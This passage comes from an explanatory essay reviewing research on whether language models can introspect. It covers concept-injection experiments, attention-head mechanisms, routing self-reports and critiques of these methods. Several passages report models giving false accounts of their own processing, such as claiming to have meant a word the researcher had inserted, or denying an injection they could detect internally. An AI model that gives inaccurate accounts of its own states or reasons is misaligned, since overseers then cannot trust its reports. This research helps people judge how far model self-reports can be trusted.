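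The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Base models often gave false positives and did no better than chance overall, so post-training seems important for this ability.

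In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the vector for bread into the activations before the word, the model tended to say it had meant to write it. Its report therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a report of an intention should. But the claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had chosen it. The model may have been checking only whether the word matched something in its earlier processing.

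### Detection that the output hides

*Latent Introspection* reports a stricter test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. A transformer stores some of its results for earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then stopped injecting it and asked the model whether it detected an injection. Information about the injection could therefore reach the model's answer only through the stored results.

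When the prompt contained no background information, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the researchers added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. An injection therefore made "yes" 1.5 times as likely under the first prompt and about 50 times as likely under the second. When a poetic text replaced the document, the probability of "yes" was 47 per cent without an injection and lower with one, so a "yes" was evidence against an injection.

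The researchers also applied the network's last step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to the vectors at earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent near layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers reduced it sharply. This suggests that some denials result from late processing that suppresses a "yes". *Latent Introspection* cites *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as further evidence. In that study, disabling the directions linked to refusals in Gemma 3 27B raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

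An injection hardly changed how the model answered questions with clear answers, such as whether water contains oxygen. But on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, its answers shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 for questions about the injection. Under some prompts, the shift was larger than for questions about the injection. Part of the effect may therefore be that the injection makes the model less certain.

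The researchers asked the model to choose the injected concept from nine options, to test whether the network also carried information about which concept it was. With the most favourable prompt, activations near the last layer identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this may show only that the injected concept is still active, not that the model recognises it as injected, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this limitation.

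The effect of the prompts depends on the model. The document about introspection raised accuracy in Qwen-32B but lowered it from 75 to 38 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that produce such reports. They gave a model a text with ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to output the label of the affected word, or "none" if nothing was injected. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help it choose among the ten positions. The researchers scored only the first token of the answer.

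Zou and colleagues identified two groups of attention heads in three small models. Gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position. One or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. To separate these roles, they copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another.

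| Model | Correct position after an injection (chance is 10%) | Correct "none" without one | Mixed run: gate heads' position | Mixed run: router heads' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 4.9% | 40.1% |

When the model reported a position in the mixed run, it was usually the one from the router heads. But when the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model often output "none", even though the position was still available in the router heads. A model can therefore deny an injection even when it contains the information needed to report it correctly.

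The averages combine very different results for different labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama named a position in 87 per cent of the runs without an injection, where the correct answer was "none". Even if it had named a position in every run with an injection, that rate would have been only 1.15 times as high. Zou and colleagues also tested only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so accuracy for concepts in general is probably lower.

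Concepts that the models located more accurately produced only somewhat larger changes in the gate heads' inputs. For the attention scores, the main change was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts located less accurately, while the heads were 1.20 to 1.80 times as sensitive to it. Whether a model reports a state therefore seems to depend on how later components respond to the state as well as on its strength.

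### An injected thought or an unusual one

Singh and colleagues question what models detect in these experiments. In Lindsey's design, the model's activations are unusual in exactly the trials with an injection, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would do as well as one that could detect an injection.

Singh and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by adding trials without an injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. The original result had replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which detected a fair number of injections and raised few false alarms. But both models also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been changed. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulation of the text and no manipulation, Llama did little better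 than chance and mostly chose the injection. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

*Latent Introspection* reports a result that fits this criticism. In some trials, the researchers told the model that they had changed its weights, when they had actually injected a concept into its activations. The false description worked about as well as the true one, which suggests that the model could not tell what kind of change they had made.

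Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection, provided the report depends on that state and not on the text. They also put the word for a concept in the text at one of the ten positions without injecting anything. The models rarely picked that position, so the word's presence alone does not explain the reports. But the test does not fully answer the objection, because a word in a list is much less unusual than an instruction to be obsessed with it.

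A model that says "I detect an injected thought about bread" is claiming that bread is prominent in its processing, that this is unusual, and that somebody injected the thought. The trials in which the model was instructed to be obsessed with bread cast doubt on the claim of injection. They do not refute the claim of prominence, since such an instruction may well make bread prominent. Singh and colleagues themselves note that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

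They also raise an objection that better controls would not remove. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect strong injections reliably without representing them as its own states. Behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether a model is following such a rule or really monitoring itself. The gate heads are a first step towards finding out, but Zou and colleagues have not shown that the heads represent the model as being in a certain state.

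### Reporting the network's own routing

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trained models to report on internal events that, unlike injected concepts, are a normal part of their processing. Researchers can record these events exactly. Proprioception is the sense by which people know where their arms are without looking. Many current models have layers that contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A typical question was which expert the router had ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat". In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right one time in 256.

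Training changes the router, so an answer recorded beforehand might no longer be true. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same forward pass he used for training. A model could also learn which expert usually handles a token such as "cat" and ignore its own state. To discourage this, he kept a table of the most common answer for each token and question, and gave much less weight to cases where the table was right.

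The models learned to answer many of the questions about routing, next-token probabilities and the predictions available at earlier layers, but they did not learn to report what share of the routing weight the top expert received. They could also answer in conversations of different lengths, and even when asked about the routing of a token in an earlier answer about routing. This ability varied a good deal between model families.

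Geiping requires the report to change when the state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. This can be tested because small differences in computer arithmetic sometimes make the router select a different expert for the same text when two are almost tied. The models usually named one of the two, but did no better than chance at identifying which one the router had selected. They may have learned to infer from the context which experts were likely. But models that had completed both stages of training answered better than chance in most tests where he deliberately changed the routing, so their reports seem to depend partly on the actual state.

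After training on routing, the models made fewer claims to have human attributes, such as being able to scratch somebody's head. But they were not more truthful in general, and their activations were no easier to read with probes. So we can't assume that a model that reports its routing accurately will also report its reasons or feelings accurately.

### Which reports count as evidence

A model can report only what reaches the processes that produce its words. In the experiments with Gregor Samsa, Qwen3-14B could not report the preference weights it had learned when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers. It did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced the network to store the preferences early enough for later layers to use. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, a paper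 on which representations models can put into words. In psychology, a global workspace is a store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. If language models have one, we should trust their reports about its contents more than their reports about processes that never reach it. The steps by which Claude added 36 and 59 may be such a process.

The best current evidence comes from experiments in which researchers inject a strong concept into a model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes name the concept correctly when the prompt explains the procedure, and several open models can detect or locate it under suitable prompts. Models can also learn to report their preferences and routing, but only after training on those preferences or on questions about routing. Evidence from models with up to 27 billion weights suggests that when a model rates its feelings from 0 to 9, the rating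 is a poor guide to its state before it was asked.

These results don't apply directly when a user reads "I noticed a thought about Paris" in an ordinary conversation, where no one has injected anything. The experiments don't measure how often the model would write that sentence without such a thought. Qwen-32B's "yes" was nearly useless as evidence until researchers added a page to the prompt, which made it strong evidence, so a rate measured under one prompt may be badly wrong for another.
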